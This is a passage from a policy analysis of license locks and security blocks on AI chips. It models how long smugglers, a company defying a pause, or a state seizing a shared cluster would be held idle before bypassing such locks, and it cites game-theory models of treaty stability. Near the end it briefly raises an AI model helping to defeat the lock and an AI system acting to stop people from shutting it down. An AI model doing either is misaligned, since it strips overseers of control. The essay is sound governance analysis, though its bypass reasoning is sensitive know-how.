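When renewals stop, the holder has a stockpile of licensed running time, *S*, and needs a time *B* to get the chips running without licenses. Published work on chip licensing discusses the two separately, so the comparison here is reasoning from their definitions and not a published result. Counting both from the day the licensor stops signing, the chips run for *S*, stand idle for

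max(0, *B* − *S*)

and then run again, without licenses, until they wear out. With 30 days of licenses and a bypass that takes 100 days, they are idle for 70 days. If the bypass takes only 20 days, they never stop, and the lock changes nothing.

How much the idle period matters depends on what the holder wants to do. Let *T* be the running time its project needs. If *T* is no longer than *S*, the holder finishes before the lock closes. Otherwise, if it can save its half-finished work, it finishes on day

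*T* + max(0, *B* − *S*)

so the lock has delayed the project by exactly the idle period. The lock prevents all use beyond *S* only if *B* is longer than the chips' useful life, for which *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* plans on five years. A shorter delay can still spoil a project with a deadline. With the largest training runs growing about fivefold a year, a model that arrives a year late is well behind.

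The licensor can work out *S* from its own records, but it can only guess *B*. A holder that prepared a bypass before disconnecting has a shorter *B*.

### A thief with 10,000 chips

Suppose a smuggler diverts 10,000 chips that use firmware licensing. Each has a 6.8-day license in use and one spare in its memory. Unplugging the chips to move them wastes the license in use and leaves only the spare, so *S* is 6.8 days. If engineers need 90 days to find a firmware flaw and one more day to exploit it on every chip, the chips are idle for about 84 days. That is less than 5% of a five-year life, and most smugglers would accept it.

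Security blocks would do far more. Their allowance returns to zero without power, so the chips arrive locked and *S* is zero. If the smuggler needs a year to develop a bypass and can then unlock 10 chips a day at $50,000 each, the last chip would start running on day 1,365, and the average chip would have 960 days of its five years left. At the $48 a day assumed earlier for an H100, it would earn about $46,000 in that time, less than the $50,000 it cost to unlock.

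A smuggler interested only in money would therefore stop after about 4,200 chips, because the later ones wouldn't run long enough to repay the work. Those 4,200 would do less than 30% of the computing that all 10,000 would have done in five years. This estimate favors the smuggler, since it ignores the cost of electricity and assumes that rental prices never fall.

Attestation helps here if renewals depend on it, because the licenses of stolen chips then lapse even if nobody has noticed the theft.

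In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium, with export controls as the main defense. They make only a modest claim for firmware features, including licenses, which they say would reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work. They compare licensing to an owner's ability to deactivate a stolen iPhone. They also suggest that chips could contain accelerometers and deactivate after sustained unexpected movement, which could cut a smuggler's *S* to zero even with firmware licensing.

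The smuggling case supports their claim, though in that example only security blocks reduce the number of working chips.

### A company that defies a pause

Suppose a government orders a pause in large training runs, and a company with 20,000 chips needs another 45 days to finish one. The licensor has been sending each chip a new license every day, and each license expires in a week, so *S* is seven days. If a bypass takes the company 91 days, its chips are idle for 84 days and the run ends on day 129 instead of day 45.

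The company is unlikely to get that far. If the government needs two weeks to obtain a court order and cut off the building's electricity, the chips will have been idle for a week by the time it arrives. With three-month licenses, the chips might still be running, and the company would have gained an extra week of training. In a country where the authorities can enter the building, the lock mainly makes up for slow enforcement.

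Cutting the power is also the better-understood method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate the feasibility of an emergency shutdown as high and think it could be ready in less than a year. It requires disconnecting both the main and backup power supplies. Outsiders can then confirm the shutdown by checking the building's power draw and on-site generating capacity, and perhaps by using thermal imaging. The main drawback is that everything else in the building stops too, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing important non-AI computing with AI chips.

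A partial pause is harder to enforce with licenses. If the company may keep serving its existing models to customers, the licensor has to keep renewing the chips' licenses, so the chips never lock. The company could then secretly train models on licensed chips. Stopping it would require rules in the chips that block large training runs, or attestation and meters that can distinguish training from ordinary service.

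Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a "Compute Pause Button", are the most optimistic about licensing. They argue that it works even in air-gapped environments, and so allows global enforcement without a permanent internet connection. Licenses can expire offline, but that doesn't guarantee that the chips stay off. In their own comparison of mechanisms, they rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in resistance to tampering. Such weak protection might be enough against a company whose employees could report the tampering, but it is a poor basis for enforcement against governments.

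Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause frontier development together from 2035 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually let either government halt the chips' work at any time. A disconnected data center, however, would halt only when its license ran out. The pause is about as long as a chip's useful life, so a lock that had to hold throughout would need a *B* of around five years.

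### A state that seizes the shared cluster

Suppose the shared cluster in the story of the three countries has 100,000 H100s, and the host wants to repeat Grok 4's training run, which would take 145 days on that cluster. With firmware licensing, the host seizes the cluster just after 30-day licenses arrive and has one spare license for each chip, so *S* is about 60 days. With security blocks, each chip has a week's allowance. The bypass times in the table are assumptions.

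| Lock and preparation | *S* | *B* | Idle time | Training run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, bypass ready before the seizure | 60 days | 2 days | None | Day 145 |
| Firmware, no preparation | 60 days | 181 days | 121 days | Day 266 |
| Security blocks, method ready, 200 chips unlocked a day | 7 days | 500 days for all chips | 0 to 493 days, depending on the chip | Day 372 |
| Security blocks, no bypass within five years | 7 days | More than 5 years | The rest of the chips' lives | Never |

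In the third row, the host doesn't have to wait until it has unlocked every chip. The run needs 14.5 million chip-days, and the whole cluster completes 700,000 of them in the first week. After that, the number of working chips grows by 200 a day, so the work done between day 7 and day *t* is about

100 × (*t*² − 7²) chip-days

which reaches the missing 13.8 million on day 372. If the host waited for the last chip before resuming, it would finish on day 638.

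A smaller project might not be delayed. To run 100 copies of a finished model, the host needs about 1,000 chips, and at 200 a day it could unlock them in five days, before the week's allowance ran out. A host that started training before the seizure and had only 30 days left would finish under its old licenses in either firmware case. But with security blocks and 200 chips a day, it would finish on day 152. All these figures assume the licenses really stop. If the host can extend them with its own signature, *S* has no limit.

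Attestation adds almost nothing after the seizure, because the partners already know who has the chips. It is useful before the seizure, when its reports, along with cameras and the partners' own staff, make secret tampering inside a known data center riskier. Aarne and Petrie list such tampering as a threat separate from smuggling.

The most realistic row depends on the kind of lock. Scher and Thiergart give firmware licenses on current chips a medium rating, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They estimate one to three years of development but consider the licenses "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11, 2001 attacks. They suggest adding cameras or other tamper-evident measures, but the host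 could remove these once it had sent its partners' staff home. For a host that planned the seizure, the first row seems the safest assumption about firmware.

Ansari is more optimistic about physical locks and considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. If Ansari is right, the third row overstates what the host can do, and security blocks could prevent large training runs. Ansari worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which could put the host in the first row's position whichever lock the chips had.

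The high rating for emergency shutdown doesn't apply here because the host controls the power supply. The method works for an operator that wants to prove its chips are off, or for a government acting on its own territory.

### What an idle period is worth

A delay helps the partners only if they notice it and can use the time. They know when the licensed chips should stop, so they can check whether the building cools after that date. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If the building is just as hot a week after the licenses expire, the host may have found a bypass or brought in other chips. It could also be running heaters as a bluff, but hiding 130 megawatts would be harder than faking it. A thousand chips would draw only about 1.3 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide.

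With a few months, the partners could stop selling the host chips and spare parts, negotiate, or build a replacement data center. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around 4 months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. The 121 idle days in the table would therefore be just about long enough to build a replacement at the fastest pace so far, if the partners had chips to put in it.

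Those construction times come from a discussion of how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI agreement. The other members need time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips for a major training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would remove its large chip clusters under supervision. A host that seizes a cluster gives no notice. The lock lets the partners impose a similar delay, but its length depends on how quickly the host's engineers can defeat the lock.

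The draft treaty's commentary also considers placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. This would help because the departing state would not control the building, which no license can ensure. The partners would then have to trust the third country not to seize the cluster.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts a number on the time that rivals need. In Gan's model, two countries pause frontier AI research while one of them is six months behind. If the country behind secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart before the other catches up:

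detection time + restart time < catch-up time

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that needed ten months to detect cheating would be adequate at first but too slow a year later.

Each country in Gan's example gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 from an open race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

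*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

or when *p* is at least 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, reaching 32% takes more frequent findings and therefore more money. Once it falls below 6.9 months, after almost 19 months of the pause, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable until almost month 32.

Gan's model has no chip locks, but a lock could gain time in the same way. If it reliably kept the cheating country's chips idle for two months, the catch-up time after two years would be about 7.7 months instead of 5.7, back above the limit. This assumes that the cheating country has no unlocked chips and that the other side can restart its own. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact months matter less than the general point that a few months' delay is worth more late in a pause than at the beginning.

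### Working against the deadline

A known expiry date can also make a holder more dangerous. A holder with 60 days of licenses and no certain way to run its chips afterward has good reason to start its most valuable job immediately and skip safety tests that would use up licensed time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a related problem with fixed-term treaties, where developers who expect no renewal can spend the final months preparing to speed up.

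The partners also face a deadline, because if they believe the host is close to a bypass, they may want to act before the chips start running again. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's AI breakthrough could tempt states to sabotage or attack data centers while they still can. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They also list joint off-switches among the measures that could make such a standoff more stable.

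A small stockpile of licenses seems better because it leaves the host less time for a rushed project, and any negotiations after it runs out take place while most of the cluster is idle. The partners would still have to resist the temptation to attack a site whose chips were already idle.

The host might also use the seized chips to find a way around the lock. Suppose that people alone would need 180 days to find a firmware flaw and one day to apply it, and that an AI model running on the chips makes the search three times as fast. With a 60-day stockpile of licenses, the search finishes as the licenses run out, and the chips are idle for one day instead of the 121 days they would be idle without the model. With a seven-day stockpile, the model does 21 days' worth of searching before the licenses run out, people need another 159 days to finish, and the chips are idle for 160 days. A longer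 stockpile therefore keeps the chips running longer and also lets the host bypass the lock sooner.

That advantage of a short stockpile shrinks if the host can copy the model to unlocked chips elsewhere. The search would then take 60 days in either case, and the idle period with a seven-day stockpile would be 54 days. AI help would probably matter less for a lock that people have to defeat by hand on every chip.

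AI has already found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, so it could realistically help a holder defeat the lock. Scher and Thiergart expect very capable AI to be a particular problem for controls in hardware that is slow to replace. Their benchmark for today is a top-priority state operation with the equivalent of about 1,000 people, and they suggest that a future one might look more like 100,000 AIs at or above expert level. Defenders could use AI too, but a disconnected chip wouldn't receive their improvements. The holder might want the lock to work if an AI system itself acted to stop people from shutting it down, a possibility that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises.

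### When breaking an agreement pays

Whether a state breaks the agreement depends partly on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development with the help of FlexHEG. Each can comply with the agreement or secretly violate it. Once one side detects a violation by the other, it also abandons the limits, and an unrestricted race begins.

Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe that harms both. If *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins, the agreement is stable when

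*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable upper value for *W* and 10% as a lower value for *d*. They base the 10% partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume that the danger would be higher without any coordination. With these values, cheating pays only if *q* is above

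1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

so a state would need odds of about three to one in its favor. The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, though raising *d* to 33% brings it back to about 0.75. If *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*, or one third when *W* is 1.5, cheating never pays. (The paper gives this limit as 1/*W*, which is correct only when *W* is 2.)

In the model, losing to a rival is as bad as extinction, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real states would probably prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI. This preference makes cheating more tempting than the formula suggests, especially when *d* is low. The model also leaves out minor violations, whereas real states would have to decide how to respond to a refused inspection or a single unexplained data center.

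Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement based only on verification to be more stable than one with shared locks because of the value of *q*. When the injured side can respond at once, *q* stays near 0.5, whereas a side that finds a way around a shared lock has a higher chance of winning. However, relying on verification alone leaves both sides with a great deal of computing power ready for a sudden and dangerous race.

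Suppose the two partners' own chips also need the host's signature and have the same 60-day stockpile. In the table's firmware cases, those chips would stand idle for 121 days, while a host with a prepared bypass would run its chips without interruption. The partners could avoid this by not requiring the host's signature for their own chips.
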